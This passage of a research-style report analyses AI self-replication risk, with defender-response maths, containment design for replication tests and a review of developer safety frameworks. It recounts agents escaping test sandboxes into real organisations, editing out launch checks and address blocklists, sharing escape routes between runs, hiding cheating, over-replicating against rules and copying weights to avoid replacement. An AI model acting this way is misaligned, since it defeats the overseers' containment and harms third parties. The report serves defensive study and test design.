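Even a very thorough clean-up can fail in this way. In the branching model with a 9% chance of success and 20 attempts, the line from a single replica dies out by chance about 24% of the time. If two replicas survive the clean-up, both lines die out only about 6% of the time (0.24²). The clean-up lasts only if the defenders have also closed the routes the system used or become quicker at finding new copies.

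Defenders may change their methods once they discover what they are facing, so the reproduction number can be very different before and after the first detection. Researchers should calculate it separately for each period, because an average would describe neither, and should include the replicas that defenders remove early.

### How quickly do defenders have to act?

A replica that makes 20 attempts, each with a 9% chance of success, has a reproduction number of 1.8. If defenders remove each replica after 10 attempts, the number falls to

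10 × 0.09 = 0.9,

and in the branching model the line is then certain to die out eventually. The defenders don't have to prevent every copy. They only have to remove replicas before the average one has replaced itself.

A reproduction number just below 1 is much less reassuring than one far below it, because a line can still do damage while it is dying out. With a reproduction number of 0.9, a single founder leads to an average total of 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 replicas, including itself. If defenders start only when there are 1,000 replicas, the expected number takes about 66 generations to fall below one. Removing replicas after five attempts would lower the reproduction number to 0.45 and shorten this to nine generations.

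Air and colleagues' time of 30 to 60 minutes per copy gives a rough deadline for removal. The table assumes that failed attempts take as long as successful ones and that a replica makes one attempt at a time.

| Success per attempt | Attempts at which the reproduction number reaches 1 | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 16.7 | 8 to 17 hours |
| 9% | 11.1 | 6 to 11 hours |
| 33% | 3.0 | 1.5 to 3 hours |
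| 81% | 1.2 | 37 to 74 minutes |

At the lower success rates, a team that responds within a working day might be fast enough. At 81%, which is Opus 4.6's rate for installing Qwen on an undefended machine, people would have about an hour to detect a replica, understand the alarm and remove the replica. Only automated isolation is likely to be consistently that fast. No system has yet copied itself at this rate after breaking in, but the table shows why human responders may quickly become less useful as models improve.

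Defences can also be sufficient together when none is sufficient alone. Suppose that hardening lowers the success rate from 9% to 6%, and that monitoring cuts the number of attempts from 20 to 14. Hardening alone gives a reproduction number of 1.2, and monitoring alone gives 1.26, so the line would tend to grow in either case. With both, the number is 14 × 0.06 = 0.84, so the line would tend to die out. Testers who tried each defence only by itself might conclude that neither works.

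These calculations use the average number of attempts, which a median can hide. Imagine that defenders stop 90% of replicas after five attempts, while the other 10% land on machines that nobody monitors and make 100 attempts each. The median replica makes five attempts, which would suggest a reproduction number of 0.45. The average is

0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 14.5 attempts,

which gives a reproduction number of 1.3. The unmonitored machines keep the line going. A median detection time, such as Mandiant's ten days, therefore can't settle whether a replicator would spread, and researchers should publish the detection time of every replica.

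The simple model removes each replica independently, but defenders who understand one copy may be able to find many similar ones at the same time. Air and colleagues found that agents set up their replicas with different folders, scripts and settings, which would make such a search harder. A test with human responders would show which effect is larger.

### Devices that nobody monitors

The complaint about soft environments applies less to household devices. Homes usually have no security staff, and many Android TV boxes are poorly protected, as the Kimwolf botnet's two million devices show. The internet provider is often the defender best placed to act, because it can cut off a customer whose device is infected.

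La Nouvelle Tribune reports that when an internet provider quarantined customers whose devices were infected with Mirai, 92% of the infections were gone within 14 days, compared with 74% when customers received no notification. Quarantine left 8% of the infections in place instead of 26%, so it removed about two thirds of those that would otherwise have remained.

If infections end at a constant rate, these figures also give their average length, which is 14 days divided by the natural logarithm of 1 over the share that remains:

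14 / ln(1/0.08) ≈ 5.5 days with quarantine, and

14 / ln(1/0.26) ≈ 10.4 days without notification.

Quarantine would then cut the average length of an infection roughly in half. If a replicator makes copies at a steady pace, this would lower its reproduction number from 1.8 to about 0.96. The real effect could be larger, because a quarantined device may be unable to spread the infection even before anyone cleans it.

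Mirai is probably easier to remove than an AI replicator would be. It sits in a device's working memory and disappears when the device restarts, which helps explain why so many infections ended without any notification. A replicator that stores its weights and harness on disk might start again after a restart. The 14-day figures also cover only infections that somebody had already identified, so they leave out the time needed to find a new kind.

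On the other hand, Gemma4-26B-A4B stops working if it loses any of its 15 TV boxes. If each box stayed infected for 5.5 days on average, independently of the others, Gemma would lose one about every nine hours. It would lose between 8 and 17 boxes in the estimated 71 to 150 hours it would need to set up inference on new hardware. Gemma could keep running only by capturing replacements, which would use up some of its very slow inference. This makes provider quarantine look promising against replicators on cheap devices, and researchers could test it by removing emulated boxes at the rates measured for Mirai.

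### Removing copies from many places at once

Experiments with a single network leave out the problem that worries researchers most, which is that no single defender controls all the machines once a replicator has spread to several organisations. Air and colleagues describe this as a population with no single off switch, and their own chain of four machines involved three hosting companies.

If five organisations each have an independent 80% chance of removing every copy from their own network, the chance that all five succeed is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A copy that survives in one network can then return to the others unless they have fixed the weaknesses it used. A test could represent this with several separate networks, each with its own team of defenders. The teams would share what they learn in some runs and work alone in others. The main outcome would be the time until no working copy remains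 on any network.

La Nouvelle Tribune quotes Zhou and Freeman as concluding that people should harden their systems against replicators but also prepare for replicators to be permanent. A test with several networks would give some evidence about whether replicators would persist. If small groups of replicas survive for weeks despite competent defenders, permanent removal may be unrealistic, and defenders would do better to aim to keep the population small.

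## How can such a test be run without letting the system escape?

Testing a replicator on several networks would show more than testing it on one, but would also create more chances for an accident. A realistic test needs a network for the replicator to spread through, passwords to find and software to download, and each of these is a possible way out. In 2026, agents at Anthropic and OpenAI got out of cybersecurity tests and into the systems of real organisations. Those tests measured hacking rather than replication, but they used similar environments. A replicator that got out could also leave working copies of itself behind.

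### Downloads, passwords and access to a model

A replica often has to install software on its new machine, so a test without downloads would be unrealistically hard. Guan and colleagues gave the Toronto worm a local server that stood in for the internet. They loaded the server with software packages before the experiment, and during the runs a request for anything else returned an error.

OpenAI's agents also got software from an intermediate server, but that server could reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got online by using previously unknown flaws in the server. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that giving isolated agents access to such a server was "entirely unnecessary", but agents in a replication test need a source of software because installing it is part of the task.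 Testers can download the packages beforehand, so the server doesn't need a live connection.

Passwords used in a test should not work on any system outside it. The Toronto team accidentally packaged administrator passwords with its worm, but they did no harm outside the test because they worked only on the test's virtual machines.

An API-based replicator needs a connection to its model's provider, so testers can't completely isolate its test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises testers to allow only that connection and keep the account keys outside the environment. A relay server could hold the real key and give each replica a substitute that works only inside the test. Weight-based replicators are easier to contain in this respect, because testers can supply the weights and cut every outside connection.

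### How the Toronto team contained its worm

Guan and colleagues ran every agent in a virtual machine. Software on the physical computer, called the hypervisor, creates each virtual machine and controls its use of memory, disks and the network. Even an agent with full administrator rights inside a virtual machine can't change the hypervisor's rules unless it finds a flaw in the hypervisor. The team rejected containers because they share the core of the host's operating system, and a flaw in that core of the kind the worm exploited on Linux machines could let an agent escape.

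The containment had four layers. A firewall on the hypervisor blocked all traffic that the researchers had not allowed, and the imitation internet handled web requests. Further rules stopped the laboratory's own servers from contacting the internet, in case a request got through one of them. The last layer, launch attestation, required each new copy to get permission from a service on the hypervisor before it started. The service refused requests from addresses outside the test network, and it refused all requests if an automatic check found a fault in the containment rules.

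Launch attestation protects against accidents, such as a researcher starting the worm on a laptop, but Guan and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious person could delete the check from the code. Part of the check ran inside the agent and wrongly blocked copies on two operating systems, so the worm's parent agents edited it out and tried again. Agents also rewrote a list of forbidden addresses in their own code, but the rules on the hypervisor still kept them inside the test network.

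A safeguard doesn't count as containment if the tested system can edit it. This rules out a kill switch in the harness, a firewall on a machine the system may capture, and an instruction in the prompt. These may be useful as extra precautions, but the test must remain safe if they all fail.

The hypervisor can have flaws too. Guan and colleagues say that machines with direct access to a physical GPU had weaker isolation, and a review after the experiment found a small gap in the firewall rules. They argue that to escape, their worm would have had to exploit undiscovered flaws in well-maintained software, which it had never shown it could do. This argument is reasonable for a small model from 2025 but less reassuring for the strongest models of 2026, since OpenAI's agents found undiscovered flaws in the package server. Researchers should test these stronger models on physical machines with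 no link to any other network, even though this makes the experiment slower and harder to monitor.

The Toronto team worked with the university's research and information security offices and with Canadian authorities, but had to design new procedures for this kind of research. The team recommends that independent experts review containment separately from the science, with minimum standards for isolation, monitoring and kill switches. This review should happen before the experiment, because journal reviewers usually see a paper only after the runs are over.

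### What went wrong at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the incidents mainly to a misunderstanding with Irregular, which supplied the test environment. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but the environment was online. Neither company had checked every connection beforehand or monitored the runs closely enough to notice. The two organisations that Anthropic was able to contact had not detected anything.

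Anthropic found these incidents by reviewing 141,006 runs. That review missed some other runs with internet access, and the company later found a fourth incident among them, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

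The four incidents involved only seven runs, and checking a sample of transcripts could easily miss so few. If reviewers had read a random 5% of all transcripts, the chance of including at least one of the seven would have been

1 − 0.95⁷ ≈ 30%.

Checking the network before each run would have taken far less work than searching hundreds of millions of transcripts afterwards. Testers should also record each run's network settings so they can quickly find the affected runs if they discover a mistake.

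Anthropic's explanation changed as well. In July it considered the incidents more an operational failure than an alignment failure, since Claude had apparently believed that the real systems were part of a simulation. After studying them more closely, it concluded that the models had also interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and had been reckless. One research model stopped when it realised that its target was real. But when Anthropic restarted that model from earlier points in the same run, it usually continued the attack. Testers therefore can't rely on a system to stop when it reaches the limits of the test environment, even if it has done so once.

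The technical failure in OpenAI's case was different. Its environment was meant to be closed, but the agents found a way through the package server. OpenAI has monitors that read agents' reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

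An internal team had noticed forbidden internet access and messages between agents in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand how significant these findings were. OpenAI repaired the package server and restarted the tests, and agents were online again by 8 July. Researchers who find an unexplained connection should stop all runs that share the same infrastructure until they know the cause.

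Impossible tasks made matters worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to confirm that every task has a solution, because agents with no permitted way forward often look for one that isn't permitted. A replication test can create this problem even if it starts with plenty of vulnerable machines. Researchers should end the run once the replicas have captured every machine they can, because the only targets left are then the hardest machines and the containment itself.

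According to Anthropic, in a separate incident, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions online. Closing unintended connections would not have prevented this incident.

### What a safe test requires

These cases suggest six requirements. Some cost almost nothing in realism, while others limit what the test can measure.

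| Requirement | What researchers do | Cost in realism |
|---|---|---|
| Verify isolation | Before each run, someone outside the team tries to reach an outside server from every machine | None, though fewer runs fit into the schedule |
| Simulate outside services | Run imitation download sites, email providers and hosting companies inside the test | Agents can use only what the researchers thought to include |
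| Cap the number of copies | Set a limit outside the agents' control and end the run when they reach it | Later generations and large populations never appear |
| Keep an external power-off | Stop whole machines from outside the test network | None until someone uses it, but false alarms interrupt runs |
| Track every replica | Count copies from the hypervisor and watch the laboratory's own servers too | Little, if agents can't detect the monitoring |
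| Confirm destruction | Delete disks, snapshots and backups, cancel all passwords, and check the deletions against the count | None during the run, but nobody can restart a replica to check a result |

Someone who did not build the environment should verify its isolation, because Anthropic and Irregular each misunderstood the set-up they were using. Anthropic also advises testers to have the model itself look for weaknesses in the environment, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second isolated environment. This is a useful extra check, but a model that finds no way out in an hour might find one during a week-long run.

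Simulated services probably reduce realism the most. If an agent needs a package that the researchers didn't store, it may fail at a step that would have been easy on the real internet, and the test will underestimate its ability. Simulations can also add obstacles. One container in the Toronto network lacked a certificate that the simulated internet required, so downloads failed until the agent found a way around this. Researchers should record every failed request to a simulated service, add what was missing and repeat the run.

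A model may also notice that it is in a simulation and behave differently. Telling it that everything is simulated may lead it to treat a real system as fake. Anthropic recommends giving the limit as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") instead of a statement that there is no access. The instruction still applies if the isolation fails.

The cap on copies limits what researchers can learn about growth. In the branching model with a reproduction number of 1.8, the average total, including the founder, is about 22 replicas by generation four and about 800 by generation ten. A cap of 30 would usually let researchers estimate early growth, but not find out whether copies get worse over ten generations. They could study later generations by restarting only a few saved replicas at a time, much as Air and colleagues did, but the replicas would then no longer have to launch their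 own copies.

The power-off has to stop whole machines, because researchers who stop agent processes individually can miss one, as the Toronto team did. In two other runs, agents had arranged for their replicas to restart automatically. When OpenAI receives one of its most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity that caused it unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Palisade's agents could make a copy in that time, so machines in a replication test should pause automatically and people should investigate afterwards.

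At least one alarm should depend only on network traffic, such as one that goes off whenever data leaves the test network. Anthropic found that a monitor reading the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model repeatedly wrote that its environment was simulated.

Researchers also need to isolate the runs from each other. At OpenAI, agents working on separate tasks passed on what they had found by leaving messages on the shared package server. In a replication test, an agent that found a way to escape could share it with every other run. Sharing discoveries would also make the statistics unreliable, because the runs would no longer be independent. Each run should have its own package server, or one that agents can read from but not write to.

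### Publishing the code or keeping it back

Palisade published its source code with its paper, so other researchers can rerun the experiment, look for mistakes and try newer models. They could also fill gaps in the results, for example by running the original system against the targets that Palisade used for the second and third hops. The risk of misuse seems fairly small, since the agents ran in general-purpose harnesses that were already public and attacked simple applications with planted weaknesses. But the code saves some work for anyone who wants to build a replicator.

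The Toronto team, by contrast, withheld the model's name, harness details and code. It consulted Canadian security and defence bodies before publication, and it is working with the university on a process to vet researchers who want access for defensive work. The team published its findings because it thinks criminals and governments are probably working on similar systems, and defenders need time to prepare. This is a good argument for announcing the result, but it doesn't require releasing the code, which would help attackers who have not yet built their own worm.

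The two decisions are easier to reconcile given what each team built. If Toronto's replication tools were released, someone could use them to turn a weak model into a working worm, but withholding them keeps outsiders from testing the claim that the harness matters more than the model. Vetted access would help only if the university grants it to people who are free to publish criticism. The Toronto team could also run experiments that outsiders design, such as removing the harness's memory, and return the results without sharing the worm.

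A team that keeps its code private can still publish its stage counts, failures, time limits and containment rules. Guan and colleagues published counts for each machine and stage, which let readers recalculate the worm's success rates but give an attacker very little help.

Independent investigators can also examine private records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe six days they spent at OpenAI's offices. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May. Anthropic's agreement with METR lasts eight weeks, can be extended, and covers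 transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Investigators of a replication test would need similarly broad access, including the records of failed runs and of the checks made before the first run.

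## What does a result imply about risk and about releasing a model?

A developer that has tested a model safely still has to decide how dangerous the result makes it. Most of the agents in these experiments replicated because researchers told them to. The chance that a system replicates on its own initiative in a given session has two factors:

P(replicates) = P(tries) × P(succeeds, given that it tries).

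Capability tests estimate only how likely a model is to succeed if it tries to replicate itself. Opus 4.6 installed a working model in 81% of Palisade's runs, but this result doesn't measure how often, if ever, it would try without instructions.

A very small first factor isn't always reassuring, either. Suppose a model tried to replicate in one of every million sessions. Researchers who ran a thousand tests would almost certainly see no attempts, but a company that ran ten million sessions a day would have about ten daily.

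### What agents do under pressure

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, tried to measure the first factor. They put agents in charge of an online service and gave them a reason to make copies without mentioning copying. The agents ran on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of computers with shared software that starts and stops programs, and had permission to change how many copies of a program were running. The researchers tested 21 configurations of 18 models (three models appear both with and without extended reasoning) and ran each configuration ten times in each of two scenarios.

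In the first scenario, too many requests overloaded the service, and the agent had to restore it to a healthy level. Three copies were enough, but the prompt did not include this number. In the second, an automatic process gradually removed the agent's copies, and the agent had to keep the service available. Adding copies to the same group helped only briefly because the process kept shrinking it.

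The main measure was the overuse rate, the share of trials in which the agent made more copies than the task required. A selection of the results shows how much this rate depended on the scenario:

| Model | Overload: made a copy | Overload: overuse | Removal: made a copy | Removal: overuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 90% |
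| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 30% | 100% | 80% |
| o4-mini | 90% | 60% | 100% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5 72B and Claude Sonnet 4 were equally able to copy themselves under overload, but Qwen made too many copies every time and Claude never did. In the second scenario, their overuse rates nearly reversed. Neither a model's capability score nor its overuse rate in one scenario would have predicted its overuse rate in the other.

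Zhang and colleagues conclude that over half of the agents have "a pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled self-replication". This is a generous reading of their results. Under overload, 14 of the 21 configurations overused at least once, but only seven did so in at least half of their trials. In the removal scenario, 11 did so at least once and only eight in at least half of their trials.

It is also doubtful that the study measured an inclination to escape. Adding copies is the usual remedy for an overloaded service. The agents had permission to do it, and the copies stayed on a cluster its administrators controlled. In the removal scenario, the researchers counted the task as complete only if the agent created a separate group with at least three copies. They call this an "escape", but it was also the solution they intended. The overuse rate is better evidence of how carefully an agent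 uses the resources people give it.

A variant of the overload scenario is more worrying because some agents broke an explicit rule. The researchers added a sentence forbidding the agent to consume cluster resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped making copies and o4-mini made them in 2 trials instead of 9, but Qwen3-32B without extended reasoning still made them in 9 of 10. Zhang and colleagues write that the Claude models complied perfectly, but their results table shows Claude Sonnet 4 making copies in all ten trials. The rule did, however, leave the agents few permitted ways to do their job.

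The researchers then added a warning that failure would lead to the agent's shutdown. They report that this pressure made o4-mini more willing to replicate, but its rate rose only from 2 trials in 10 to 3, which is too small a difference to be evidence of an effect.

The UK's AI Security Institute, by contrast, has reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations. The two findings are compatible, because Zhang and colleagues gave their agents a reason and permission to make copies. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Meinke and colleagues in which frontier models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that they would be replaced. Specific circumstances can therefore produce such attempts, but nobody has shown how often those circumstances arise in ordinary use.

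In September 2026, OpenAI published six reports of unexpected model behaviour. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, some models inserted instructions for future versions of themselves, and one told an agent to ignore OpenAI's instructions and hide its cheating. Passing on instructions is part of self-replication, but none of the six cases, as described, involved setting up a copy on another machine. OpenAI warned that the reports describe individual cases and do not show how often such behaviour occurs.

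### When a person supplies the motive

None of this evidence about inclination matters much if a person releases a replicator deliberately, since that person supplies the motive and can train an open-weight model not to refuse. What counts is whether anyone who has the model wants to do it. Suppose a million people download a model and each has a one-in-a-million chance of using it this way. The chance that at least one of them does is

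1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

The numbers are invented, but they show why the good intentions of nearly all users offer limited protection. Capability is therefore more useful to measure for open-weight models.

A company that hosts its own model can correct a mistake after release by adding filters, closing accounts or withdrawing the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document that explains how the company meets its legal duties, lists monitoring after launch as one way to find out whether a model needs more safeguards. A developer can't monitor a model that runs on somebody else's computer. It can delete the download page, but not the copies that people already have, and anyone with a copy can put the files online again.

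A decision to publish weights therefore also affects what people will be able to do with them years later. Qwen3.6-27B copied itself in a third of the Palisade runs that it did not refuse. Alibaba can't withdraw the published weights if somebody builds a harness that doubles this rate.

Developers can argue that one more open model makes little difference when similar models are already available. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, calls this kind of argument "marginal risk analysis". It requires the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the risk report if the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. The argument is sound for a model that is no better at replicating than those already public. But if each new model is slightly better than the last, every developer can use the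 argument in turn while the total risk keeps rising. Comparing each model with those available on a fixed date would prevent this.

### How developers' rules treat replication

Replication was prominent in developers' safety rules in 2023 but has since become less so. The first version of Anthropic's policy included a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation. A comment on the forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the threshold's wording as "early signs of autonomous self-replication ability". A model that reached the threshold would have needed the stricter safeguards that Anthropic calls ASL-3.

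In October 2024, version 2.0 turned the threshold into a checkpoint. If a model reached it, Anthropic would test the model further and speed up work on stronger safeguards, but would not automatically have to apply them. Anthropic said it had originally chosen replication to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. It no longer believed that these abilities, at the level it had first considered, required ASL-3.

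Anthropic dropped replication from the thresholds in version 3.0, released in February 2026. Version 3.4, in force since July, has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for automated research, and one for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. The last comes closest to replication, but it applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. A small open-weight model spreading through neglected servers would meet neither condition. Anthropic could still discuss replication in its regular risk reports, but outsiders can't tell from the policy what test result would make the company act.

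Critics objected to the change as early as version 2.0. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* criticizes the new policy for not covering models that copy themselves out of the company, beyond noting that autonomous replication may deserve attention. The old policy aimed at "containment", which included stopping a model from leaving, but the new one dealt only with security against theft.

OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025. Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Autonomous replication is in a separate group of research categories. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the research categories as areas that could cause severe harm but don't yet meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking. Air and colleagues point out that replication therefore no longer delays a release.

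The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists five criteria: the danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. The experiments of 2026 strengthen the case on the first two, since researchers have now watched systems replicate from end to end and counted how often they succeed. A population of replicas that nobody can remove would also meet the criterion of irreversibility. The best remaining argument for OpenAI's position is about severity, because a slow model on cheap devices may do little damage and nobody has shown that a replicator could survive competent defenders.

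In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi rejects defending only against threats that can be described in detail, and considers this approach especially unsuited to autonomous replication. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* is more favourable and calls the research categories a good addition, but raises the concern that OpenAI might not notice a model undermining its safeguards. Thezvi's objection has some force, because a developer that waits for a detailed threat model may publish weights in the meantime.

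A cybersecurity threshold would detect only part of the self-replication risk. In Palisade's runs, a test that stopped at the break-in would have missed all of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6.

Replication reappears in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. One example in its highest tier for loss of control is a model that "can acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". But the same tier describes a model that outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects. The Toronto worm ran on a fairly small model from 2025, so a system may be able to spread long before it reaches this tier. OpenAI calls its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except those for self-improvement.

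Google DeepMind made a similar change to its Frontier Safety Framework. The first version, from May 2024, had a threshold for models that could acquire resources and keep copies of themselves running on rented hardware. The February 2025 version replaced it with thresholds for other abilities.

The rules are changing again, and the stated reasons are hacking and self-improvement, not replication. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's tighter safeguards to the Hugging Face incident and early evidence about the hacking ability of its Astra model. By November, the company had introduced safety cases and was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, according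 to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic is considering an update to preserve human control over the development of new models.

### What would justify saying that a model can't replicate?

A developer that wants to publish a model's weights may claim that the model cannot replicate itself. This is much harder to support than the claim that it can, because even repeated failures might be due to the test rather than the model.

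The first requirement is strong elicitation. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can on a task, and it is strong if the testers put in at least as much effort as a capable attacker would. For an open-weight model, that includes further training to remove refusals and improve the relevant skills, since anyone can do this after release. Strong elicitation also requires trying several harnesses. Zhang and colleagues deliberately used one minimal harness for every model, which makes the comparison fair, but a failure with only that harness would be poor evidence that a model lacks the ability.

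Anthropic's policy once set specific numbers, such as 1% of computing power for elicitation and a sixfold buffer. Version 2.0 replaced them with general requirements to match the effort attackers would probably make and to estimate informally how further research would affect the results. Anthropic explained that specific methods go out of date and that the science of evaluation was too immature to justify a precise buffer. These reasons are fair, but the change leaves outsiders with less to check. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do.

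The developer also needs enough trials. If each trial succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of no successes in *n* trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost −3. GPT-5 produced no working model in the 47 Palisade runs it did not refuse, so the upper bound is 3/47, or about 6%.

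If a system that copied itself had the same record and made 20 attempts, its reproduction number could still be above 1, so 47 failures would not even show that its population would shrink. Lower bounds require many more trials:

| Failures in a row | Upper bound on success per attempt | Chance of a success in 20 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 88% |
| 60 | 5% | 64% |
| 300 | 1% | 18% |
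| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2% |

Three hundred runs are feasible, since 13 machines could finish them in about a day if each run took an hour. Repeating one prompt 300 times would not be enough, though, because all the runs might fail for the same avoidable reason.

The bound for GPT-5 covers only the conditions that Palisade tested, which were one harness with a single command-line tool, one target with one planted weakness, a particular set of prompts, and a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model to install. One reason to expect a different result under other conditions is that GPT-5 never started the model server, and a person could write a program for that step in advance. Failures at many different steps would be better evidence that a model can't replicate itself than repeated failures at one step.

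Harnesses and training methods improve, so a claim that a model can't self-replicate also needs a safety margin. Testers can create one by giving the model more help than attackers are likely to have soon, such as a prepared installer, hints after each failure, or a start from halfway through the chain. A model that fails even with this help is still some way from completing the chain unaided, but it is already close if it succeeds with a single hint.

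The claim should come with a list of changes that would call for a new test. OpenAI says that when it accepts a risk, it records the foreseeable circumstances in which its justification might no longer hold. For replication, these would include a new public harness, a cheaper way to run large models, a training method that raises scores on long tasks, or a success by another model of similar ability. If the new test shows a greater risk, a company that hosts its model can restrict access the same day, but a developer that has published the weights can only warn people, so it needs stronger evidence and a wider safety margin before release.
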